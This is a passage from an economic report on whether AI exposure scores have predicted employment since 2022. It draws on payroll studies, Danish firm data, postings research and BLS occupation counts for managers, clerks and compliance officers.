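
The full 2023 rubric does not define "equivalent quality", so a rater who imagines a careful reader will probably not label a report E1 if it needs the firm's own records. But an employer who knows that nobody reads the report might accept a generic one from a plain chatbot, and by that employer's standard the rating is too low.

If the officer's employer accepted generic text for all four E2 tasks, those tasks would become E1. The officer's beta would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and alpha, the score for a chatbot alone, would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The employer could also replace site visits with a questionnaire that a model fills in, although no rater would call a site visit exposed. As with the two importers in the earlier example, the difference depends on what happens after someone files the report.

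But a document that nobody usually reads can still find a reader. An employer deciding whether to automate it has to weigh the savings against the chance of trouble. The automated version is cheaper overall if

savings per report > *p* × (extra chance of a serious error) × (cost of that error)

where *p* is the probability that someone reads the report closely. Suppose a report costs $400 in staff time and $20 with AI, so the saving is $380. The AI version has a serious error 10% of the time and the human version 4%, and an error that someone discovers costs $100,000. If *p* is 2%, the expected extra cost is 0.02 × 0.06 × 100,000 = $120, and automation pays. At 10% it is $600, and the firm should keep its writer. The break-even point is about 6.3%.

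AI also changes *p*. A regulator that had staff to read one report in fifty could have a model read all of them. With *p* close to 1, the expected extra cost would be about $6,000 per report, so sloppy automation would no longer be worthwhile. Firms would then need either much better AI or people who check carefully. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the production of unread paperwork will be permanently automated.

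A case from Australia shows that an unexpected reader can matter. In 2025 the government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalizes job seekers who miss their welfare obligations. A university researcher found that the published report cited academic work that didn't exist. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to return part of its fee. The department said the findings hadn't changed, so for its purposes the report had worked despite the invented references.

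### Changes in compliance work so far

There is little evidence on how AI has affected compliance staffing, partly because many departments seem to have barely started using it. In Regology's *The state of regulatory compliance in 2026* (2026), more than 80% of respondents said they rely mainly on manual processes, and the same share track their obligations in spreadsheets. Regology sells compliance software and benefits from making its customers look behind. But even if the true shares are half as large, stable compliance employment so far is weak evidence of what the technology could do.

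The same survey suggests that somebody reads the documents, or at least checks what they describe, since about a third of respondents said their organization had already faced fines or penalties and another 41% expected to. Respondents also named administrative tasks, research and keeping up with rule changes as the least enjoyable parts of the job. That matches Ghia's finding that workers most want to give up tasks they find pointless, so compliance staff may welcome AI for paperwork more than project coordinators would.

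Banks provide the clearest precedent for how quickly staffing can change, although it predates language models and involved hiring rather than cuts. Trebbi and colleagues quote a letter from JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who expected the bank to add 13,000 employees to its regulatory, compliance and control work between 2012 and 2014, as rules and enforcement became stricter after the financial crisis. A bank that can hire that many people in three years because regulators are strict could presumably let many go if regulators became lenient.

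Auditors have used automated tools for longer, but it is unclear how the tools have changed their work. In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the country's largest audit firms weren't formally monitoring how such tools affected the quality of their audits. Without that monitoring, a firm that cuts its junior staff can count the hours it saves, but it may not discover any loss of quality until a client whose accounts it approved collapses.

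## Whether exposure scores have predicted employment since 2022

Economists have used payroll and unemployment records to check whether employment in occupations with high exposure scores has fallen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### The before-and-after comparison

Most of these economists use the same design. They sort occupations by exposure score, measure employment in the high-scoring and low-scoring groups before and after the release, and compare the changes:

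gap = (*H*₁ / *H*₀) / (*L*₁ / *L*₀) − 1

*H*₀ and *H*₁ are employment in high-exposure occupations before and after the release. *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the same for low-exposure occupations.

The best-known example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of US payroll records. According to its August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

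Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Attributing the whole gap to AI assumes that exposed jobs would also have grown by 10% without it. They might not have, if something else hurt office work at about the same time, such as rising interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

The comparison is also valid only if AI didn't affect employment in the less exposed jobs. If graduates who couldn't find office work took jobs in shops or hospitals, each of them would count twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. If the two groups were the same size, an 11% loss and a 10% gain could come almost entirely from workers taking jobs in one group instead of the other, with total employment nearly unchanged.

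Putting occupations in the wrong exposure group can also hide part of AI's effect on employment. Suppose AI cuts employment by 20% in jobs that are truly exposed and has no effect elsewhere, but a quarter of the jobs in each group belong in the other. Employment then falls by 15% in the "high" group and 5% in the "low" group. The measured effect is a decline of about 10.5% in the high group relative to the low group, roughly half the true effect. Errors of this size are plausible, since language models applying the same rubric can disagree on 40% of task labels.

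Researchers can relax the assumption about interest rates and similar shocks by comparing workers within the same firm. In outline, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate

log(employment) = *a*(firm, exposure group) + *b*(firm, month) + *g*(exposure group, month)

*a* is the number of people the firm usually employs in each group, *b* is the change that affected the whole firm that month, and *g* is the gap between groups. If higher interest rates lead a bank to cut every kind of job by 5%, *b* accounts for the cut. If the bank instead stops hiring analysts but keeps its tellers because customers need them, the difference is counted in *g* and looks like an effect of AI.

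### Young workers in exposed jobs

The payroll records come from ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The study's sample covers millions of people at tens of thousands of firms, and its main results use the 2023 exposure scores. The November 2025 version reported a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, with the firm-month terms included. Employment of older workers in the same jobs was stable or growing.

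*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap, measured as a simple ratio, grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 16% figure does not belong to the same series, because the simple ratio has no firm-month terms to account for each firm's overall hiring. Estimates that include those terms still point the same way, but they have become more sensitive to the exact specification.

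Several details fit an explanation based on AI. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work and exposure to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates peaked.

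Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't tell from the data how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues applied the same design to online résumés from large firms in the United States and the European Union, up to October 2025. Early-career employment fell in both regions, and fell more in the more exposed groups. Once they controlled for firm-level shocks, the declines were about the same size in both regions, which makes a purely American cause less likely. But employment trends differed greatly between occupations with similar scores, and between junior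 and senior staff within the same occupation.

The scores predict employment less well across workers of all ages taken together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job loss and no comparable gap among experienced workers. In EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), the unemployment rate of the most exposed fifth of US workers rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025, but the rate of the least exposed fifth rose faster.

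### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's release is a poor dividing line for before-and-after comparisons. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming benefits. This chance is normally much lower in exposed occupations such as computing than in unexposed ones such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before the release, and had disappeared in some quarters after 2022.

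The timing matches the rise in US interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT came out. Exposure appeared to have a large and highly significant effect after the release when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model. When they let rates affect exposed and unexposed jobs differently, this effect was no longer significant and added less than 0.001 to the share of variation the model explained.

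This is a serious problem for studies that use the release date without such a control, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Interest rates and AI use both rose in 2022 and 2023, so a model that attributes the whole change to rates could be counting some of the effect of AI as an effect of rates. Frank and colleagues' other argument is harder to answer. Claims by people from exposed jobs leveled off from 2023 to 2025, while AI use kept spreading.

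Unemployment insurance claims are a poor measure of a hiring slowdown because graduates who never get a first job usually can't file them, so the payroll gap could widen without any change in claims. To cover this group, Frank and colleagues analyzed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts had, and those differences also appeared before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. Both could be right, since the decline may have started for one reason and continued for another.

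Frank and colleagues also matched graduates to university syllabi. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models can handle spent less time looking for a first job. They were also paid more if they went into highly exposed occupations. The pay figures are estimates from a private data company's model, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if employers no longer valued those skills.

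### Firms that adopted AI

Two Danish studies identify which firms use AI, which exposure scores don't do, and they reach different conclusions about employment. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. For *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched an official survey of firms' technology use to monthly wage payments.

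| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations | Firms in the technology survey, all occupations |
| Adopters | Workers who use chatbots, and workplaces that encourage them | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Compared with | Similar non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT | Each firm's own 2021–2022 trend, then non-adopters in the same industry |
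| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Result | Effects on earnings and hours above 2% ruled out; no change in workplace employment | Employment 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement, since employment at the adopters in the central bank's study fell further behind each year. It can't explain all of it, because the gap was already 6% after two years, roughly when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end.

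The comparison groups differ too. Even when their employer did nothing to encourage it, about 40% of the workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey had used a chatbot at work. If chatbots reduce hiring whether or not a manager endorses them, some of the effect would show up in the comparison group and the estimate would be too small. In Bonin and colleagues' study, firms chose whether to adopt AI. Firms that already planned to slow their hiring may have been more likely to adopt it, so Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline.

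The whole decline in the central bank's data comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15% below trend by late 2025. Larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people but didn't lay off more, and the number of workers with under two years' tenure at adopting firms fell by about a quarter relative to trend.

Exposure seems to be a reasonable guide to which jobs shrink within firms that use AI. At these firms, employment in exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Even large adopters moved staff from exposed to unexposed jobs while their total headcount stayed on trend.

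Exposure scores are a worse guide to employment across the whole economy. Danish industries with more exposed work lost employment, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to AI adoption. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard similarly found that early-career employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the United States, but that firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. Researchers with exposure scores but no data on AI use would have attributed the whole decline to AI.

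### Which tasks AI takes over

Job postings respond faster than employment. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analyzed hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries and found that, after ChatGPT's release, postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI can automate many tasks (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026).

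Klein Teeselink and Carey argue that two equally exposed jobs can change in opposite ways, depending on which tasks AI takes. In one of their examples, a human resources specialist hands the paperwork to AI and spends the day on difficult employee relations. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so pay rises. In another, AI does the specialized part of a junior software engineer's job, and pay falls because more people can do the rest.

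A project coordinator seems closer to the HR specialist, since AI takes over the reports and leaves the negotiating to the coordinator. If so, pay would rise, but beginners would find the job harder to enter. In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink worries about where future experts will come from if AI does the tasks people now learn from. An exposure score is the same whether AI does the easy tasks or the hard ones.

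Postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection. The researchers think this is because firms unsure about what AI will do are reluctant to hire people they can't easily dismiss. If so, some of the fall reflects employers' expectations of AI rather than work that AI already does. Postings can also fall without any loss of jobs. If fewer people quit, a firm can advertise less and keep the same headcount.

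### Correlations with overall employment

The labor economist Gad Levanon compared exposure scores with employment growth in 2023–25 across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, using the 2025 release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of 1.1 million workplaces. An occupation can shrink just because its industry does, so he first adjusted each occupation's growth to remove the average change in the industries that employ it.

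The correlation between exposure and employment growth across occupational groups was +0.28 for the ability-based index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, so the more exposed groups grew slightly faster. It was +0.05, practically zero, for the 2023 scores of Eloundou and her co-authors. If exposure meant displacement, both correlations should be clearly negative. Clerical jobs shrank, while management, engineering and science jobs grew, even though both indexes rate much professional work as highly exposed.

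Levanon calls the scores "broken", but his data don't support so strong a claim. With 29 groups, the rough 95% range around the correlation of +0.05 runs from −0.32 to +0.41, so a modest negative relationship is still possible. The test covers only white-collar work, so it can't show whether the scores correctly separate desk jobs from manual ones. It also omits occupations concentrated in a single industry, such as most of health care and education. The 2023–25 figures pool several years of surveys and contain little information from 2025.

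Levanon's result doesn't contradict the payroll study either. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall in that age group lowers the occupation's total employment by 1.9% over three and a half years, or about half a percentage point a year. Growth rates in Levanon's groups differ by several points a year, so an effect that small would be very hard to see.

Some evidence from the whole workforce supports the scores. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) compared data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, for October 2022 to March 2023 with data for the same months two years later. Their score rises as AI improves. A customer service representative's exposure is scored at about 50% with the first chatbots and above 80% with reasoning models. Occupations whose exposure rose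 more had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Unemployment rose mainly in the first year and employment fell in the second, which is a plausible order if AI was displacing workers.

Dominski and Lee's detailed results don't match the other studies very well. They found larger effects for workers under 30 and over 50, whereas the payroll records show no gap among experienced workers. They also found the largest employment losses in the most analytical occupations, many of which grew in Levanon's data. The household survey was not designed to represent single occupations, so they excluded those with few respondents. Still, their study is one of the few tests in which the scores predict lower employment across all ages.

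Official projections provide little support for the 2023 scores, as Massenkoff and McCrory's test suggested. Song, Brand and colleagues found in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* that occupations with similar scores had projections ranging from steep decline to strong growth.

#### Combining several scores

Single scores also predicted unemployment risk poorly in the decade before ChatGPT. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a dozen measures against unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. The measures included early forecasts of automation, Webb's patent scores and simpler measures such as the share of workers with a degree. The best one explained 10.7% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months, while a forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne explained 0.1%.

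Together, the exposure scores explained 29.1%, or 29.8% in the published version that Lund and colleagues cite. A model with education, skills, state and season explained 57.9%, and adding the scores raised this to 76.2%. Frank, Ahn and Moro conclude that the scores capture different aspects of exposure and advise against relying on just one.

The combination of scores may predict unemployment less well than it appears to. The unemployment records sort claimants into only 22 broad occupation groups. A model with a dozen measures and freely chosen weights can reproduce many of the differences between them, whatever the measures mean. The model did well on data the researchers had held back, but if they held back rows at random, it had already been trained on the same occupations in other months. A better test would fix the weights in advance and predict a later period. The data also end before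 ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how well any mixture of scores predicts the effects of language models.

### Why the scores predict so little

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, so many studies cover a period before most firms had done much with it. Slow adoption also fits the widening gaps in the US payroll records and at the Danish adopters. It does not fit Humlum and Vestergaard's result well, because most employers in their 11 occupations had already adopted chatbots and the records still showed no change. In their survey, 85% of chatbot users said they had moved the time they saved to other tasks.

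Growing demand could also hide displacement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites research by Johnston and Makridis, who found that more exposed US sectors gained employment up to 2024. If half of the exposed occupations shrink by 10% and the other half grow by 10%, the average change is zero, although AI may have changed all of them. Exposure scores by design combine occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks with those where it mostly helps, and the payroll records show such a split between the two groups.

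If the popular scores mostly track desk work, as Rai argues, they will correlate with job losses in any slump that hits offices harder, including one caused by interest rates. Frank and colleagues' 2026 result is an example, as are the three quarters of the Danish industry pattern that adoption doesn't explain. A negative link between exposure and employment is therefore weak evidence for a score unless the researcher also shows that the shrinking employers use AI.

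The scores may also measure the wrong thing. Ignoring how long each task takes doesn't seem to be the problem, since Bagnoli and colleagues reweighted the 2023 scores by time and got nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.97 for beta. Levanon blames how the scores treat judgment and accountability. They count judgment as an input that AI could supply, and they miss accountability because it belongs to a position and so doesn't appear on any task list. He thinks the jobs at risk are those whose output an employer can specify and check.

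None of these explanations accounts for everything. The evidence from adopting firms suggests that the scores are right about desk jobs as a whole, especially for junior staff, but Levanon's correlations suggest that they can't rank one kind of office job against another. Nearly all the jobs whose output is hard to define are office jobs, so the scores have done worst at the ranking that matters for them.

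### Tests that separate clear from unclear output

None of the employment studies sorts jobs by how easily an outsider can count or grade the results. Levanon comes closest by considering how easily an employer can specify and check a job's output, but he does not score jobs on this. He applied the idea after seeing which occupations had shrunk, and he concedes that his explanation for secretaries, whose numbers recently stopped falling, is after the fact.

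The August 2026 revision of the payroll study divides occupations in a related way, by the kind of knowledge they use. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. The kind of knowledge an occupation uses doesn't always match how clear its output is. Compliance officers, for example, apply written rules, but their output is hard to define.

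Another measure separates tasks that carry out work from tasks that judge it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that employment grew more slowly in desk jobs made up mostly of execution in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. Because the trend began before 2022, the same pattern in recent data is not enough to show an effect of language models. However, these jobs shrank faster between 2022 and 2025 in sectors where more firms had been using AI in 2017. The measure is also a poor guide to whether a job's output is easy to define, since writing a press release counts as execution even if no one can value the result.

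The reinforcement learning index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* has the most relevant ratings. Its eight dimensions include whether anyone can verify a task's result and whether the task leaves something a person can inspect and grade. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest, and chief executives rank much lower than on the 2023 scores. But the index averages these two dimensions with six others, such as how easily software can simulate the task's setting, and its creators haven't compared it with changes in employment. They describe it as a guide to where pressure may concentrate, not a forecast of how many jobs will remain.

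## Employment since 2022 in coordination, signaling and compliance jobs

Official job counts allow a rough version of the missing test comparing jobs with clear and unclear output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employee counts for about 830 occupations, based on the same employer survey that Levanon used. This report's own comparison, in the table below, combines the Bureau's counts from *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* with the ILO's 2025 exposure scores.

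Each American occupation has the exposure score of its nearest match in the ILO's index. Compliance officers have the score for government licensing officials, and the others have the average score of a broad group. General managers have no good match.

| Occupation | ILO exposure | Jobs, May 2022 | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in jobs | Change in mean pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management specialists | 0.49 | 843,910 | 1,066,670 | +26.4% | +9.0% |
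| Human resources managers | 0.39 | 181,360 | 220,660 | +21.7% | +12.7% |
| Public relations managers | 0.39 | 64,280 | 74,850 | +16.4% | +9.8% |
| Compliance officers | 0.43 | 359,640 | 417,070 | +16.0% | +14.8% |
| Human resources specialists | 0.49 | 835,360 | 912,430 | +9.2% | +12.2% |
| General and operations managers | 0.39 | 3,376,680 | 3,503,020 | +3.7% | +9.8% |
| Executive assistants | 0.46 | 503,390 (May 2020) | 459,910 | −8.6% since 2020 | +21.3% since 2020 |
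| Customer service representatives | 0.52 | 2,879,840 | 2,595,750 | −9.9% | +13.1% |
| Receptionists | 0.52 | 1,011,170 | 910,180 | −10.0% | +14.0% |

Only the customer service representatives have output that is easy to count, such as calls answered and complaints closed. Combined employment in five jobs with unclear output (general managers, project specialists, HR specialists, compliance officers and receptionists) grew by 6.0% between the two dates, slightly more than the roughly 5% growth in total employment in the survey. One of the five grew by a quarter and another shrank by a tenth.

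The difference in exposure scores is too small to plausibly explain the large gap in employment. Project management specialists and receptionists score 0.03 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, though the two lowest-ranked occupations in the table have the highest scores.

These counts lag behind events because each estimate pools six rounds of the survey. The May 2025 figures use answers from November 2022 to May 2025, and the May 2022 figures use answers from November 2019 to May 2022. The two periods don't overlap, and the second begins in the month of ChatGPT's release, so they are fairly well suited to a before-and-after comparison. However, the first period includes the pandemic, and the second mixes months when few firms used AI with months when many did. The bureau adjusts each workplace to its recent size, so the lag is in the mix of occupations within workplaces. If firms cut a tenth of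 their receptionists in the last of the three years and none before, the published count would fall by only about 3%.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the standard error of its May 2022 count of compliance officers at 1.6%, too small to explain a 16% rise.

### Pairs with similar scores

Receptionists and customer service representatives are the closest match in the table. They belong to the same broad group in both the American and the international classification, and employment in the two jobs fell at nearly the same rate. This comparison shows no sign that having a person at the front desk protects a job from automation.

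Most receptionists' jobs may have little to do with status, though. In May 2022, a third of receptionists worked in the offices of doctors, dentists and other health practitioners, and another 7% worked in personal care businesses such as hair salons, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Patients rarely choose a dentist because of the front desk. These receptionists mainly book appointments and answer questions, so online booking could replace much of what they do. The national count is weak evidence about the minority whose job is to impress a law firm's clients.

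Public relations specialists and translators are a better match on the 2023 scores. Human raters gave interpreters and translators a beta of 82.4% and public relations specialists 80.6%. A client can have a second translator check a translation, but can't easily find out what a press release achieved. Levanon found that the number of translators fell between 2023 and 2025, while the number of public relations specialists stopped growing but did not fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 52,060 translators and 283,380 public relations specialists in May 2025.

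The survey leaves out the self-employed, so it records a lost job when a translator loses a staff position and continues as a freelancer. Levanon therefore treats the measured decline in translators' employment as an upper bound. Employment of publicists has stalled, and he expects some of the professions that have stopped growing to start shrinking.

Computer programmers and software developers are a third pair. In the official classification, programmers write code to someone else's specification, and developers design the software. Both jobs are highly exposed to AI, and programmers were near the top of the rankings based on Claude use. An employer can check a programmer's work against the specification, but judging a design takes longer. Employment of programmers fell between 2023 and 2025, while employment of developers grew by about 2% a year. Part of the fall occurred because employers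 have been reclassifying programmers as developers for years. The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 also make the comparison harder to interpret.

In the two professional pairs, the job with less clear output did better, and in the clerical pair both jobs did the same. This weakly supports the idea that unclear output protects jobs. Engineers fit the idea poorly, because their designs can usually be tested, yet in Levanon's figures their employment grew faster after 2023 than before the pandemic. With so few pairs, the effect of unclear output can't be separated from the effect of holding a professional rather than a clerical job.

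### Managers grew while clerks declined

Levanon's figures show the trends before language models. Each is an occupation's yearly growth in percent, relative to the average job and adjusted for industry.

| Occupation or group | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers of a function, such as HR, finance or IT | +4.7 | +5.5 |
| Business operations specialists, including compliance, HR and project staff | +4.3 | +3.1 |
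| HR specialists alone | +6.6 | +1.6 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Supervisors of office staff | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Information and record clerks, including receptionists | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Customer service representatives alone | +3.2 | −4.2 |

The number of HR specialists grew by 9.2% in three years, or about 3% a year, while total employment grew by 1.7%. But this growth was much slower than in the years before the pandemic. Recruiting software could be one cause. Another is the end of the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, because firms that hire fewer people need fewer recruiters.

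Supervisors of office staff coordinate other people, as project managers do, but their numbers began to fall along with the clerks'. Levanon attributes this to having fewer people to supervise. It is the clearest example in the official data of a coordinating job declining because the team shrank. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted 1.4 million of these supervisors in May 2025.

#### Fewer layers in the news, more managers on payrolls

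The estimated number of people in management occupations in the United States rose 12.9%, from 9.86 million in May 2022 to 11.13 million in May 2025, although companies such as Amazon have announced cuts to management. The number of other employees per manager fell from about 14 to about 13. It should have risen if American firms were flattening their hierarchies on a large scale.

The cuts that companies announce are also small relative to the number of managers nationwide. A company that removed 10,000 managers would get wide news coverage, but it would lower the national count by about 0.1%. The standard error of that count in May 2022 was 0.6%, or about 59,000 people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the survey could miss several cuts of that size.

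Employment of general and operations managers, who oversee several departments, grew by only 3.7%, more slowly than total employment, while employment of all other managers grew by 17.7%. This could mean firms are cutting the generalists who pass information between departments and hiring more specialists, which would fit the prediction that AI reduces the need for coordination. It could also mean employers have become more precise about job titles.

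The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of general managers at 2.35 million in May 2020 and 3.38 million in May 2022, a rise of 44%. No hiring boom was that large, so much of the rise must come from changes in how the survey classified or estimated managers. Some of the growth in management since 2022 may also come from such changes.

Estimated employment of general managers fell in the latest year. *General and Operations Managers*, a wage website's page based on the bureau's data, gives a count of 3,584,420 for May 2024, which is 2.3% above the May 2025 figure. The newest year makes up roughly a third of each estimate, so if the estimate were a simple average, a fall of 2.3% would mean that the newest year was about 7% below the year it replaced. The bureau's model is more complicated than that, but a decline among general managers may have begun in late 2024 or 2025, too late to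 be visible in a three-year comparison.

In May 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted project management specialists together with a residual category of business specialists, 1.44 million people in all. In May 2021 it counted 743,860 project management specialists separately, so the two figures are not comparable. Their number grew by 13% over the following year, before ChatGPT was released, and has grown by an average of 8% a year since.

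Employers may still be getting used to the new category and moving people into it. Moving people from the residual category would not change the combined total, which was 2.15 million employees in May 2025, about 49% more than in 2020. Some of that growth may reflect changes in the survey's methods or people moving in from other occupations. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that AI caused a large loss of project management jobs before mid-2025.

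#### Men and women

The split between managers and clerks probably also affects men and women differently. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026, Pew Research Center) compares household survey data from 2017–19 with data from January 2023 to June 2026. Among men, estimated employment fell by 4.9% in occupations with an exposure score of 0 and grew by 17.8% in those with a score of 3.5. Among women, it fell by 0.1% and grew by 0.5%. For men and women combined, employment grew more in occupations with higher exposure.

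Women hold most receptionist and secretarial jobs, so falling clerical employment could cancel out their gains in exposed professional jobs. Clerical work can't fully explain the gap, because workers without a bachelor's degree account for most of it and many of them work outside offices. A researcher who looked only at total employment would see growth in exposed jobs but miss that women had gained almost nothing from it.

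### Why clerical jobs fell

AI is an obvious explanation for the decline in customer service jobs, where chatbots and self-service portals now handle many questions. The timing fits reasonably well. The number of customer service representatives fell only 0.7% between May 2022 and May 2023, to 2,858,710 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and then fell 9.2% over the next two years.

One reader of Levanon's article suggests instead that companies hired too many administrative and customer service staff between 2020 and 2022, had to cut back anyway, and blamed AI because that sounded better to their boards. Levanon's industry adjustment can't distinguish this from automation, because the excess hiring could have been concentrated in the same occupations.

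Judging by earlier counts, a correction after a hiring boom does not fully explain the decline in customer service jobs. The occupation had 2,833,250 employees in May 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and grew only 1.6% by May 2022. It then shrank by 9.9%, far more than was needed to undo that growth. The number of receptionists rose 2.9% from 983,150 in May 2021 to its 2022 level, then fell to 7% below the 2021 level. Because these figures pool several years of data, they would hide part of a short boom, and the correction could be larger than they suggest. It would still have to be several times larger to account for the whole decline.

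The number of executive assistants fell by 8.6% between May 2020 and May 2025, but their problems began long before chatbots. Levanon found that secretaries as a whole were already losing ground before the pandemic, a decline usually blamed on calendar software and executives typing their own e-mails. In 2023–25, the number of secretaries as a whole grew slightly faster than employment overall, which Levanon attributes to earlier automation having removed their simplest tasks. If he is right, executive assistants might have been expected to do best, because they do the most coordination of any secretaries.

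#### Pay rose in shrinking jobs

Pay can help test whether AI explains a fall in employment. If employers want fewer receptionists, their number should fall and their pay should grow more slowly than other workers' pay. If receptionists leave for better jobs, their number also falls, but employers have to pay more to keep the rest.

Mean pay rose by 14.0% for receptionists and 13.1% for customer service representatives, compared with 9.0% for project management specialists and 9.8% for general managers. On its face, this looks more like workers leaving than employers replacing them. The labor market was unusually tight in 2022, and wages for the lowest-paid workers rose quickly.

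The pattern doesn't rule out AI as a cause, though. If chatbots take over the simplest calls, firms may cut their lowest-paid staff first, which would raise the average wage even if nobody got a raise. The median would rise too, and for customer service representatives it rose 19%, from $18.16 to $21.53 an hour, faster than the mean. Occupational averages can't separate the two explanations, but following the same workers over time would.

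### Compliance officers kept growing

Compliance jobs have grown steadily, from 359,640 in May 2022 to 383,620 in May 2023 and 417,070 in May 2025. The bureau's occupational profile gives a higher figure for 2025, 436,400, probably because it includes people outside the survey, such as the self-employed. Mean pay rose by 14.8%, the most of any occupation in the three-year comparison. When employment and pay both grow faster than elsewhere, the likely cause is rising demand from employers.

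This happened even though raters consider nearly every compliance document exposed to AI. Growing regulation could explain it, as could AI itself if firms need people to check automated decisions. Most employers also may not have automated the documents yet.

Corporate compliance is only part of this count. In May 2022, federal, state and local government employed 131,200 compliance officers, more than a third of the total, while lenders such as banks employed 12,530, or 3.5%. The number of government officers depends on public budgets, so it is a poor measure of how many people banks need to write reports. The survey also places corporate compliance managers in a category called "managers, all other", with many unrelated jobs, so even a large change in their employment would not appear in the compliance officers' row.

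### Evidence from other countries

The American split between managers and clerks may not hold elsewhere. Bagnoli and colleagues compared large firms and found that job losses linked to AI exposure were concentrated in large, highly exposed occupational groups in the United States, but were more closely related to changes in entry-level jobs in the European Union. The American finding fits the fall in customer service employment, one of the largest occupations. The European finding suggests that assistants to publicists or project managers could be at risk even where total employment looks stable.

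Bagnoli and colleagues also cite two national studies with different results. In Finland, Kauhanen, Maliranta and Nurmi used population-wide records and found no clear difference in employment or wages between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink found job reductions concentrated in junior positions, mostly because firms hired fewer people.

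The Finnish result is a reason to doubt that exposure alone was enough to cut clerical jobs by a tenth. But it covers only the period to late 2024, and Bonin and colleagues found that Danish firms using AI fell further behind their trend in 2025. Neither the Finnish nor the British research separates jobs by how hard their output is to define.

### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories mix growing and shrinking occupations, and its projection for customer service already looks mild. The bureau expects employment in the occupation to fall 5% by 2035, but it fell about 10% between the May 2022 and May 2025 estimates. At that rate, it would fall 29% in ten years. A three-year trend is not a reliable forecast for a decade, but the bureau's projection would hold only if the decline slowed sharply, even though the technology is improving.

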